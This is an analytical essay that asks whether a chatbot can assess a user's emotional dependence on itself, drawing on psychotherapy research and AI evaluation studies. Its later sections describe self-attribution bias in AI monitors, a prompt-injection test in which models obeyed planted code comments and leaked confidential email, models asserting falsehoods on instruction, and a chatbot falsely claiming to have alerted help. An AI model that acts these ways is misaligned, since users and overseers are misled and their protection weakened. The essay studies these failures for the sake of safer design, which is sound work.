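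These results are weaker evidence than they seem that therapists fail to notice deterioration. Of the first 70 notes, 41 did not mention the client's progress. Six recorded no change and two recorded improvement, so the therapists were demonstrably wrong in only eight cases. A therapist who spent the hour on a client's breakup may have noticed that the client was getting worse but written only about the breakup. Hatfield and colleagues assume that good therapists record deterioration, but admit that this may not always be true. Also, a single investigator classified the notes.

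The omissions in the notes matter in practice even if the therapists noticed more than they wrote. In a separate survey by Hatfield and colleagues, 10 of 36 psychologists said they would consult a colleague if a client got worse. Of the 21 notes that suggested any awareness of deterioration, one recorded a consultation about the case and another a consultation about medication. The survey covered different therapists, so this does not prove that anybody failed to do what they said they would. But consultation, like supervision, depends on what the therapist has noticed, and a chatbot that refers worrying conversations to a reviewer would have the same weakness.

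### Judging the relationship

The user in the earlier example asked her chatbot about their relationship, not about her symptoms. The closest thing therapy researchers have studied at length is the working alliance, which is the bond between client and therapist and their level of agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy. Researchers often have both people rate it on matching questionnaires.

*A meta-analytic examination of client–therapist perspectives of the working alliance* (Tryon, Blackwell and Hammel, 2007) pooled clients' and therapists' ratings of the alliance from 32 data sets covering 2,331 client–therapist pairs. The two ratings correlated at 0.36 after correction for the unreliability of the questionnaires, so the therapist's rating accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the client's. A therapist who thinks the alliance is strong is somewhat more likely to have a client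 who agrees, but the client will often disagree.

Clients and therapists may agree only modestly about their relationship because they see it from different positions, rather than because the therapist is involved in it. Tryon and colleagues compare their agreement with that in a large national survey, where parents' and teachers' ratings of the same children had correlations of 0.35 and 0.37. Parents and teachers agree about as well as clients and therapists do, even though they are not rating their relationship with each other.

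Therapists rated the alliance lower than their clients did, by 0.63 of a standard deviation on average, whereas vanity would be expected to make them rate it higher. The gap was especially large for clients with substance abuse problems (0.96) and much smaller in therapies of 40 or more sessions (0.20).

Hartmann, Joos and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of therapist perceptions of patients' alliance*, point out that therapists rate different things on different questionnaires. On the most common one, they give their own view of the alliance, so a lower rating than the patient's does not quite show that they underestimate how the patient sees it. On another, the Helping Alliance Questionnaire, they guess the patient's view, which is the real test of whether they can read the patient. In the five data sets where Tryon and colleagues could isolate that questionnaire, the difference between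 therapists' and patients' ratings was only 0.17.

Hartmann and colleagues used the same questionnaire with 26 therapists and 98 patients in Germany and found a much larger difference, 0.64, again because the therapists guessed too low. So therapists seem to underestimate their patients' view of the alliance, but it is not clear by how much.

The average also hides errors in both directions. The therapists in Hartmann and colleagues' study guessed too low when patients rated the alliance highly and too high when patients rated it poorly. Some of that is a statistical artifact, since any wrong guess about a patient who gives the top score must be too low. But the errors also varied with the therapists' feelings about the work. Therapists who found a case stressful and unrewarding underestimated the alliance most. Those who felt effective and at ease tended to overestimate it, and so were more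 likely to miss a patient's unhappiness with them.

This is roughly what the theory of countertransference would predict. It also means that a simple correction won't work, because a therapist's error depends on how the week has gone. If therapists always flattered themselves, one could mark down everything they reported.

Modesty can do harm too, because a therapist who underestimates how much she matters to a client may not see that the client has come to depend on her.

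### Measuring dependence on a therapist

Dependence differs from a good alliance, and researchers have built separate questionnaires to measure it. Geurtzen, Keijsers and colleagues (2018), in *Patients' care dependency in mental health care*, developed the Care Dependency Questionnaire with 742 Dutch outpatients. Patients rate its 18 statements from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree). Five statements concern submissiveness, such as presenting every decision to the therapist, and four concern the need for contact, such as dreading the end of treatment. The other nine concern a lack of perceived alternatives, the patient's belief that nothing and nobody else can help.

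Geurtzen and colleagues dropped the statement "My therapist really understands me" and four similar ones because they seemed to describe a normal, healthy bond and correlated only weakly with patients' own sense of being dependent. They kept "Only my therapist can help me with my problems." By that logic, the woman's message to her chatbot is worrying because of the word "only," not because she feels understood.

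In the older Client Attachment to Therapist Scale, published by Brent Mallinckrodt and colleagues in 1995, clients rate 36 statements about their therapist. The scale distinguishes secure attachment from two insecure kinds. Avoidant-fearful clients distrust the therapist and expect rejection. Preoccupied-merged clients long for more contact and may wish to be at one with the therapist. Preoccupied-merged attachment is the closest of the three to dependence, and a client could score high on it while thinking the therapy was going very well.

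Clients fill in both questionnaires themselves, so the scores measure how dependent clients feel, not whether their therapists would have noticed. The alliance studies give some reason to doubt that therapists would notice, but they aren't conclusive, because a client's dread of ending therapy may be easier to see than a lukewarm opinion of it.

Strong dependence on a therapist is fairly common. *"I Need You!" Patients' Care Dependency Patterns During Psychotherapy for Personality Disorders* (Geurtzen, Karremans and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which between 5% and 18% of current or former patients said they had felt highly dependent on their treatment or addicted to their therapist. It also cites a study in which about 29% of 134 people who had been in therapy for depression felt worse after it ended because they missed talking to the therapist.

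It is much less clear whether this is bad for patients. Some clinicians regard dependence as a side effect that prolongs treatment. Others think a patient has to depend on a therapist for a while to get better. Both groups can cite the 2018 study, in which more dependent patients had worse symptoms but also a better alliance with their therapists.

Geurtzen and colleagues' later study followed 113 patients with personality disorders through nine months of group therapy and found that two parts of dependence changed in opposite directions. The patients' need for contact with their therapists rose steadily, from an average of 3.5 to 4.3 on the seven-point scale, while their sense of having no alternatives fell from 4.6 to 3.6. Patients with a larger fall in their sense of having no alternatives had larger reductions in symptoms. Changes in the need for contact had no detectable relation to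 how well the treatment worked.

These results are tentative. Many questionnaires were missing, and only 35 patients had the complete records needed for the main analysis of change over time. Feeling better may also have helped patients see alternatives, rather than the reverse. Geurtzen and colleagues also cite a study of depressed patients in which higher dependence predicted worse outcomes.

But if the pattern holds, an assessor who judged dependence by how much patients wanted to see their therapists would have thought these patients were getting worse, while one who asked where else they could turn for help would have thought they were improving. A chatbot can easily detect a user's eagerness to talk to it, but it learns about her other sources of help only if it asks or she mentions them.

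The treatment in this study also had a fixed end, unlike a person's use of a chatbot. Geurtzen and colleagues suggest that therapists may have reduced dependence by discussing the end of treatment and the support patients could get from family and friends.

### Giving therapists the questionnaire results

If therapists miss things that their clients would report on a form, one remedy is to show them the results. Lambert (2015) explains that he and his colleagues built their system to predict treatment failure while the therapist still had time to respond. The client fills out the OQ-45 questionnaire before a session. Software then compares the score with the expected course of recovery and sends the therapist a colored signal. Green means that treatment is on course, yellow means that it is off course, and red means that the problem is more urgent.

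Lambert's address summarizes five controlled trials of this feedback, four of which assigned clients at random. Among clients whose scores triggered a warning, 20% finished treatment worse off if the therapist received no feedback. The share fell to 15% when the therapist saw the warnings, and to 8% when the therapist also got tools for working out what had gone wrong. Feedback made little difference for clients who were on course.

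Later, larger reviews found weaker support for feedback. Kim de Jong and colleagues pooled 58 studies in 2021 and found that treatment with feedback reduced symptoms by about 0.15 of a standard deviation more than treatment without it. The benefit was only slightly larger, at 0.17, for clients who were off course. A 2016 Cochrane review by Tony Kendrick and colleagues found too little evidence to support routine monitoring for common mental disorders. Feedback probably helps a little on average, and Lambert's early trials probably overstated the benefit.

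Lambert helped create the OQ-45 and co-wrote the Hannan and Walfish studies, so much of the case that therapists are poor judges of their own work comes from a researcher who was judging his own instrument. This is a reason to give more weight to the pooled estimates, though not to dismiss his results, which he reports with their limitations.

The effect may be small partly because therapists do not always act on what they receive. De Wilde Brand and colleagues interviewed ten therapists and ten patients at a Dutch clinic for personality disorders, where a research assistant not involved in the treatment assessed patients every three months. The therapists said that they did not always treat the results as a serious reason to change the treatment. But one patient said that his therapist had learned from the assessments that he was injuring himself, which the two had never discussed.

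### Is involvement the problem?

None of the studies above gave an outside clinician the same sessions and compared the clinician's judgments with the therapist's. The studies therefore do not show that therapists misjudge their cases because they are involved in them, or that an outsider would do better.

In Hannan and colleagues' experiment, involvement in the case was not the only difference between the therapists and the rule. The therapists relied on what came up in the session, while the rule used numerical scores from the client's own answers. It also applied the same threshold to every client, where the therapists used their intuition. Either difference could have produced much of the gap. An outsider guessing from a recording of the session might also have missed most of the 40 clients.

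There is good reason to suspect that he would have. Walfish and colleagues connect their findings to research, going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, in which clinicians' predictions seldom beat simple statistical formulas. Early studies included forecasts of whether prisoners would violate parole, made by people who had not spent a year treating those prisoners and so could not have been biased by doing so.

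A 1971 study that Lambert mentions gives further reason to doubt that therapists misjudge their cases because they are involved in them. Irvin Yalom and Morton Lieberman examined people whom group sessions had harmed. The leaders were very poor at identifying these people, while the other members were much more aware of the damage. The members were participants too, but unlike the leaders, they were not running the group and perhaps had less reason to believe it was working.

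Other evidence suggests that a second opinion can help without the therapist stepping aside. In Hartmann and colleagues' study, therapists at a day clinic were less experienced on average than those in private practice, but they underestimated the alliance less. Hartmann and colleagues think case conferences and supervision may have helped, but the patients and the treatment also differed between the two settings.

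The self-injuring patient is a similar case. The assessment came from outside the relationship, but it was also an interview with 70 set questions, and the therapist might have learned the same thing by asking those questions. Perhaps the patient would have found it harder to tell his therapist. In that case an outside interviewer would have an advantage, but a monitor reading only the transcript would not share it.

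Clients can misjudge their therapy too. Jarrett (2014), in *The mistakes that lead therapists to infer psychotherapy was effective*, describes a paper by Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues, who argue that neither therapists nor clients can tell well from personal experience whether a therapy has worked. The OQ-45 avoids some of this difficulty because the client reports how she has been over the last week rather than evaluating her therapy, and software compares her answers with those from earlier weeks. Similarly, a chatbot's user might judge poorly whether she is dependent but still give a usable answer about whom she has talked to since Sunday.

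Therapists' record is therefore a strong argument against relying on a participant's unaided impression, but a much weaker argument for preferring an outsider's. The missing comparison between therapists' and outsiders' judgments of the same cases is expensive to make, because someone has to record the sessions and pay a second clinician to sit through them. A similar comparison costs very little with language models. A researcher can ask the participating model to rate a user's dependence, give the same transcript and instructions to a fresh instance, and see whether the two ratings differ.

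## The case for letting the model watch for dependence on itself

The evidence that therapists are bad at spotting clients who are getting worse is mostly about their unaided impressions. A model assessing its own relationship with a user doesn't have to rely on such impressions. Its developer can give it written criteria and questions to ask, and it can compare the criteria with everything in its context before it replies. So one can accept this evidence and still think a chatbot should watch for dependence on itself.

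### Why the model is well placed

The woman in the opening example asked her question at night, in the middle of a conversation. A separate monitor might produce a better rating by morning, but the model she is talking to has to reply that night, and she may take even a change of subject as an answer. The developer can therefore either prepare the model for direct questions like hers or leave it to improvise.

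The model can also ask her questions, which is probably its biggest advantage over a monitor that only reads the transcript. Most of what separates reliance from dependence happens away from the chatbot. If she never mentions her sister, the monitor can't tell whether the two have stopped speaking or had lunch yesterday.

The model can also reread whatever is in its context, while a therapist may forget how a client was doing several weeks ago. If the woman wrote in March about friends she saw every weekend and now writes that she has nobody, the model can ask her what changed.

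This works only if the product's memory feature saved the March conversation and inserted it into tonight's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard called safety context, which combines safety signals from different conversations. OpenAI tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence. A similar feature could collect signs of dependence, though that software, rather than the model, would then do part of the monitoring.

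Written criteria also help. The statistical rule that beat therapists at predicting deterioration applied the same threshold to every client. A language model is less consistent than a formula, because small changes in wording can change its output. But it doesn't get tired, and it follows the same instructions for every user.

Unlike a therapist, the model also earns no fee, so it loses no income by telling a user to log off. Its training may still have made it sycophantic or given it self-attribution bias, a tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents the action as the model's own. But researchers can measure those biases and developers can try to reduce them, while no one can do the same for a therapist's need to earn a living.

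Finally, the model can respond without passing the conversation to anyone else. Some users who would strongly object to a stranger rating their private conversations would accept a question from the chatbot they already confide in. The privacy is incomplete because the company may still store the conversation, but most people would rather have a company store their words than have someone read and judge them.

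### What developers ask of their models

Developers already give their models some of this work. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the guides, which the company calls taxonomies, that it wrote for several kinds of sensitive conversation. Each guide explains what these conversations look like and what the model should and shouldn't do in them. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the model's.

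The taxonomy for emotional reliance distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning patterns of use. Its main example of a concerning pattern is exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. The woman's message suggests attachment but doesn't mention harm to any of these, so the model has only half the evidence it needs to apply that description.

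OpenAI also published a sample reply to a user who likes talking to AI more than to real people. The model thanks the user, says it is there to add to what people offer, not to replace them, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. This is a decent reply, but it contains no judgment about whether the user is dependent, and it would suit a shy person with three close friends about as well as someone with none.

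OpenAI relies only partly on the participating model. ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions, and the company moves some sensitive conversations to safer models, so a user may start with one model and finish with another.

Anthropic takes a somewhat different approach in its constitution for Claude, which describes the values the company trains the model toward. The constitution treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. In a post on protecting users' well-being, Anthropic adds that Claude should respond with empathy and be honest about its limitations as an AI.

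The endorsement test handles some cases better than a list of warning signs would. A housebound man who talks to a chatbot every night may have thought it over and decided that these conversations are the best part of his day. A model seems to have little reason to talk him out of them.

But if dependence can involve self-deception, as the International AI Safety Report's definition allows, some of the most dependent users will sincerely endorse their reliance, and the test will miss them if the model takes them at their word. The woman in the example is an easier case because she has asked whether she relies on the chatbot too much, so she hasn't fully endorsed her reliance.

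### What the tests measure

OpenAI tests its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations that indicate emotional reliance. Another language model grades the replies, and a reply passes if it contains nothing that OpenAI's policy disallows. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 50.7% and the October version scored 97.6%.

That is a large improvement, but some of it may come from how OpenAI chose the conversations. OpenAI says it built the test around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A model will score badly on a collection of its own failures, and a different model might do better on them without being better in general. But OpenAI also estimates that the update reduced noncompliant replies in recent real conversations by about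 80%, which suggests that much of the improvement was real.

Clinicians found a smaller improvement, with 42% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o in 507 difficult conversations about emotional reliance. The automated scores imply about 95% fewer failures than the August version of GPT-5. The two figures don't contradict each other because they have different baselines, but the automated grader may accept answers that a clinician would reject. Across OpenAI's mental health, suicide and reliance conversations, clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

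None of these figures measures how well a model judges dependence. A model could pass by giving the sample reply to everyone who sounded lonely, without distinguishing dependent users from the rest. It could also judge a user correctly and fail because it worded its reply badly. Every conversation in the test indicates emotional reliance, so the score can't show how often a model would treat a healthy user as dependent.

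The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, made a similar complaint about a later OpenAI model. He saw no improvement in its scores on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and noted that these measured only whether the model had violated the policy. To test the model's judgment, researchers would need to establish independently which users were dependent. They would then ask the model to rate each user, and count both the dependent users it missed and the others it wrongly flagged.

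OpenAI still tests for emotional reliance. It reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of tests for users under 18 that includes emotional reliance, although the largest gains were in other categories. OpenAI trains the model not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real-world relationships, and not to encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. These rules cover only the model's own conduct, so it could follow all of them without detecting that a user was badly dependent on it.

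Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, has no section on emotional reliance. (The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced upgrades to both in November.) The mental health tests cover suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating. In the conversations about eating, Anthropic's experts noticed that the model was less likely than its predecessor to promise unconditional availability or present itself as a confidant. They considered this an improvement, partly because it might encourage users to look for support elsewhere.

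Two of Anthropic's other findings suggest that written instructions help, which supports giving a model written criteria. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases when it had no system prompt (standing instructions from a developer), and in 94% with the default instructions on Anthropic's own website. The samples were small, so the margins of error are wide (14 and 7 percentage points, respectively), but the gap is still large. If a companion app's developer omits such instructions, the same model may be much worse at watching for dependence.

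Anthropic's reviewers also found that the model sometimes loosened limits it had set earlier in a conversation. This weakness matters more for dependence than for most risks because dependence can take months to develop.

### Recognizing trouble and acting on it

A model might judge a user correctly and still reply badly. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with simulated users. The researchers collected 40 reports of people who had developed or deepened delusions while using chatbots, and used a language model to create 30 fictional people from them. Ten had what the researchers call emotional dependence, a delusional romantic or intimate attachment to the chatbot. The others believed the AI was conscious or godlike, or that they had a divine mission.

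One of the ten is a 22-year-old barista in Portland, Oregon, who has just been through a breakup. She stops eating real meals and says she doesn't need food because the AI fills her up emotionally. Later she scratches her forearms raw and believes only the AI would understand.

Another language model played each person in 16-turn conversations. The person began with casual talk, then showed mild distress, then moderate distress, and in the last four turns hinted at harming themselves or someone else. The person's dependence stayed fixed throughout. Each person also had a matched version with the same distress but no delusion, to show what difference the delusion made. The researchers ran 4,200 conversations with six chatbots. A judge model scored the replies, and its safety scores agreed well with those of human raters.

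The chatbots recognized distress easily. When asked to rate it before replying, they gave the highest available rating in at least 88% of the final four turns, whether or not the user was delusional. But some didn't act on it. The small open model OLMo-3-7B suggested outside help in 37.2% of those turns when the user was only distressed, and in 8.3% when the user was equally distressed but also delusional.

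GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 supported a delusion, or let it pass unchallenged, in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% to 61% for the four open models. They also suggested help more often when the user was delusional. So a model that is part of the conversation doesn't necessarily play along with a delusion, at least in conversations of this length.

Aquilina and colleagues then tried to fix the four weaker models by having them assess the user before each reply. Assessing distress reduced the number of replies that enabled harm, but the benefit disappeared when the user was delusional. In the best method, the model decided whether the user was delusional and recommended a response before writing one. This reduced its support for delusions, but the models were often wrong about who was delusional. Llama-3.1-8B flagged delusions in 62% of the turns that had none, and OLMo missed 80%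 of the turns with delusions.

In these trials, the assessment ran as a separate pass over the conversation, and the software gave the result to the model before it replied. This setup is closer to a separate monitor running on the same weights than to a chatbot that monitors a conversation while taking part in it. The results support combining an assessment made outside the conversation with a response made inside it.

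One finding is especially worrying when the model is a party to the relationship it is assessing. In delusional conversations, models that had gone along with the user's premises for longer were less likely to suggest help (a correlation of -0.44). Aquilina and colleagues call this accumulated acceptance "narrative debt". The correlation doesn't show that going along with the user caused the later failure to suggest help, since a model that is bad at challenging premises may also be bad at suggesting help. But it is consistent with a model's earlier replies constraining its later ones, and a chatbot that a user has confided in for months has given many earlier replies.

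These results apply only loosely to the woman in the example. She thinks that the chatbot understands her, which is a much less extreme belief than thinking that it has replaced food. Spiritual and messianic delusions produced the most harmful replies, so the overall figures may overstate the problem for the ten people with emotional dependence.

### Training a model to report on itself

Suppose the chatbot had told the woman weeks ago that it would be lonely without her. A chatbot that monitored itself well would report that remark. Ordinary training can discourage this, because a grader who reads such an admission may give the model a lower reward.

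A method called confessions tries to remove that incentive. The model answers the user as usual, then writes a second text about its own conduct, such as whether it followed its instructions. The developer rewards the second text only for honesty. The two rewards are separate, so admitting that the answer was bad doesn't lower the answer's reward.

A model's reports on its own replies could be a good way to find replies that need to be reviewed for dependence. If a model reported that it had discouraged a user from seeing her friends, a reviewer would know where to look in the transcript and could tell whether the report was true. Because the reports can be checked this way, a developer could also train the model on many of them.

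But the method can't do much about errors of judgment. A model that classifies "I'll always be here for you" as ordinary kindness can honestly leave it out of its confession. And before the developer can reward an honest report on whether the user is dependent, somebody has to know the answer. The transcript doesn't contain it, so the model could sincerely give the wrong one.

Anthropic used an automated classifier to flag training episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of training tasks, the classifier flagged 0.18% of Claude Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. It flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates may be higher. These figures are encouraging for a model's reports about its actions, such as whether it told a user that it would miss her, but they are little evidence of whether it can judge how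 those words affected her.

Less encouragingly, Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow system prompt instructions to assert things it knew were false, if it judged the falsehoods to be low-harm. Many companion apps use another company's model, with instructions written by the app's maker. If those instructions told the model to say it missed users, it might well consider that harmless.

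### What the model could say

So what should the chatbot tell the woman? It has no good basis for a verdict, and refusing to discuss the question would be unkind. Its reply could go something like this:

"You've told me that I'm the only one who understands you, and we've talked most evenings for several months. I can't tell from that whether you rely on me too much. What happens on an evening when you can't talk to me? I'm not a neutral judge, because I'm what you'd be relying on, and the company that made me may benefit if you keep talking to me. Is there someone who knows you well you could also ask?"

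The reply starts with what the model has observed, much as a therapist does when testifying as a fact witness. The model should mention the months of conversations only if they are in its context. If it has only tonight's messages, it should say so, because the user may assume it remembers everything.

The question about evenings without the chatbot helps to separate a habit from a loss of control. There is little cause for concern if she reads a book or goes to bed early, but more if she lies awake waiting for the service to come back, or has tried to stay away and couldn't. The next question is who else she can turn to. As with the patients in group therapy for personality disorders, her eagerness for contact may matter less than whether she thinks she has anyone else.

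The model shouldn't ask all of this at once, because someone who has just confided that only the chatbot understands her does not want to be questioned at length.

The model's admission that it isn't neutral is meant to give her a reason to get a second opinion. It won't make the model's opinion more accurate, and it might even make her trust the model more, since people tend to like candor. Models can already produce such caveats. In Anthropic's interviews with Mythos 5.1 about its own welfare, the model often noted that it might be giving positive answers only because of its training.

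The person outside could be her sister, an old friend or a doctor. If she can't think of anyone, that is important to know, and the model could help her look for a counselor or a local group. It should also keep talking with her after making the suggestion, because going quiet would feel to her like another refusal to listen. It must not falsely claim to have alerted anybody, as at least one chatbot has, because she might then wait for help that isn't coming.

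She may press for a yes or no. The model could then give a provisional opinion and its reasons, because endless questions would become a way of avoiding hers. For instance, it could say that she has described losing touch with people she misses, and that this seems worth taking seriously. The model should keep its opinion to what she has described and avoid words like "addicted" that sound like a diagnosis.

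This approach avoids most of the conflict between comforting a person and evaluating her. The model gathers information as a good listener would and leaves the judgment to her, or to someone she chooses. If she had made the remark without asking the question, the model should do even less. It could ask whom else she has talked to lately and continue from her answer.

### The cost of a false alarm

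A model that wrongly tells a user she is dependent can harm her. She may feel ashamed of something that was helping her, and give it up with nothing to replace it. She may stop confiding in the chatbot, or move to one that never raises the subject. People with few other relationships have the most to lose, and a model is also most likely to flag them.

False alarms would be common if a model screened everyone for dependence, because dependence appears to be rare. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened attachment. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, in a study of Claude conversations, found signs of reliance and dependency in about one in 2,500 interactions.

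Suppose a model screens 100,000 users, 150 of whom are dependent, and flags 90% of those 150 and 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 135 people and wrongly flag about 1,000, so nearly nine out of ten people it flagged would not be dependent. OpenAI acknowledges the same problem in a footnote, where it compares its detection of rare conversations to testing for a rare disease.

But the woman in the example differs from a random user because she called the chatbot the only one who understands her and then asked whether she relied on it too much. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people who do this are dependent. Even a cruder judge, which caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, would flag 27 people correctly and 7 wrongly. A model can therefore be much more forward with someone who raises the subject than with someone who just chats every evening. These rates are invented,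 and nobody knows the real ones, which is another reason for the model to avoid verdicts.

Saying nothing can also harm the user. If the model reassures a user who is dependent on it, she may put off asking anyone else for months. A model trained only to avoid insulting people would give many such reassurances.

The two kinds of mistake are easier to balance when the model asks a user about dependence instead of telling her she is dependent. If it wrongly tells a lonely person that she relies on it too much, she can lose her main source of comfort, while an unnecessary question takes only a few seconds to answer. If she replies that she spent her last evening without the chatbot at her sister's house and enjoyed it, the model can drop the subject.

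## Whether models go easy on their own conduct

A chatbot that asks a user about dependence before offering an opinion still has to decide when to ask. If it judges its own conversations leniently, it will ask too rarely. Researchers can test for this by having a model rate the same text twice, once presented as its own work and once as a stranger's.

### One action, two ratings

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) ran this test on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the model's own. The researchers compared three ratings of the same action. For the baseline rating, they put the action in the user's turn of a new conversation and asked the model to judge it. For the "previous turn" rating, the action was in the model's own last turn, and the user then asked for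 a score. For the "same turn" rating, the model acted and scored the action in a single reply.

In one task, the models wrote patches (small changes to a program) for real software problems, and the researchers ran each project's own tests to find out which patches worked. They picked problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, to get plenty of plausible but wrong patches. In another task, they used prompt injection, planting comments in the code that posed as the project maintainer's instructions to do something unsafe. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed. In an email task, a model handled a company's correspondence and could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

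The researchers used a score called AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

GPT-5 rated its own patches almost perfectly in a fresh context, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. This means it put about 1 pair of patches in 100 in the wrong order in a fresh context, and 8 to 11 in the other two settings.

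Although an AUROC of 0.89 would still be respectable for many purposes, the ratings rose mainly for patches that failed their tests. This is the worst kind of error for a monitor, which is meant to catch bad work.

The results for unsafe actions were more alarming. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a planted instruction when it judged the patch as its own earlier work. In the email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. These examples are extreme cases, and not every model showed the bias on every task.

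### Why the position of the text matters

Telling a model that it wrote a patch usually had little effect on how leniently it rated the patch. Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure patches in a fresh context and changed only what the prompt said about their author, attributing them to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Large shifts appeared only when the patch was in the model's own turn.

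*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that stated authorship affects models' ratings. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200, then rated selections of this kind on a seven-point scale. The wording of every ingredient was fixed, so no model could favor its own prose. All ten rated selections labeled as their own higher than selections labeled as another language model's, by about 0.4 points on average, and false labels had as much effect as true ones.

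The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A gap of 0.4 on a seven-point scale is about 7% of the range, and half a point on Khullar and colleagues' scale is 5%. So a label probably has a small effect, while position can have a much larger one. Chae and colleagues could detect the label's effect because they collected 4,800 ratings.

Placing text where a model's own work would appear was often not enough to bias its rating. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the formats that made them look like its own work, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. The bias was strongest when a model rated text it had actually produced, but it sometimes appeared with other text, such as prewritten scenarios about phishing emails and fake technical support.

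This makes the problem easy to miss. A developer checking a self-monitoring model will naturally use a fixed set of examples, most of them written by people or other models. The model might score 0.99 on those and 0.89 on its own work after release. A company that tested its companion chatbot on conversations written by last year's model would run the same risk.

Nobody has established how a model's own text has this effect. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models could sometimes tell that someone else had written the text in their turn, but largely from surface cues. Claude Opus 4.5 cited certain formatting tags as a sign, and removing the tags changed its answers substantially. So a model may respond to familiar wording and layout without any deeper sense of having written the text.

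Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of code, and found that more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias.

The baseline in these experiments is the same model reading the same action in a new conversation, and its ratings were much better. Khullar and colleagues consider the failure relatively easy to avoid in this way. Developers may skip this step because a follow-up question in the same conversation is simpler to set up and cheaper to run.

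When the woman asks her chatbot whether she relies on it too much, she puts it in the previous-turn position. The replies that may have fostered her reliance appear in its own earlier turns, and the current model wrote them unless a different model was in use at the time. Confessions, the method in which a model reports on its own conduct after answering, put the model in much the same position. Rewarding the report for honesty may offset some of the leniency, but a developer would have to check this on the model's own conversations.

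### Errors the model does not correct

Khullar and colleagues asked the model for a rating, but usually a model has to notice a problem without being asked. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. A model will correct a user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3, but it may end its reply without correcting the same error when the error appears in that reply.

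Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as the share of a model's ability to correct errors that is lost when the error is in the model's own turn. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is the user's, and in 28% when the same error is its own. Its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average for 14 open models, none of which reasoned at length before answering, was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

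The models could evidently find the errors, because adding the single word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training data. Most of the example conversations that developers use to train such models contain no self-corrections, while examples written by reasoning models contain many. Further training on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76%.

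These errors were planted, however. When Tsui moved models' own mistakes into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch some of the rest. A fresh context can only help a model catch errors it is able to recognize, and it may not recognize many of its own.

A companion chatbot that tells a user it would be lonely without her probably won't raise the remark as a problem months later, even if it would criticize the same remark in another chatbot's transcript. Its developer would have to prompt it to review its own messages.

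### Preferring its own text

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favor its own text when comparing it with another's. This is often a matter of taste, and it can be justified when the model's answers are better. Self-attribution bias occurs when a model's rating of the same action changes with where the action appears in the conversation, so it can't be a matter of taste.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated justified from unjustified self-preference by using mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. Strong models favored their own answers mostly because those answers were correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer over a rival's in a mathematics test and only one of the two was correct, its answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its answer was wrong and the rival's was right,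 it still chose its own 86% of the time. Weaker models made more mistakes but were less likely to prefer their own wrong answers.

A model may favor its own wrong answers because it can't judge the problem well, rather than out of vanity. If it got a problem wrong, it often doesn't know how to solve it, so it is also a poor judge of other solutions. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from a different model. If the judge voted for the substitute just as often, authorship didn't explain its vote. This control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the earlier results lost their statistical significance. The remaining 10.4% was detectable in some models, especially on translation, instruction following and questions about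 language.

The two groups also disagree about whether reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced unjustified self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues used a stricter control and found the benefit inconsistent, with Qwen models often favoring themselves more after reasoning. Given these findings and the results on self-attribution, longer reasoning is a weak remedy.

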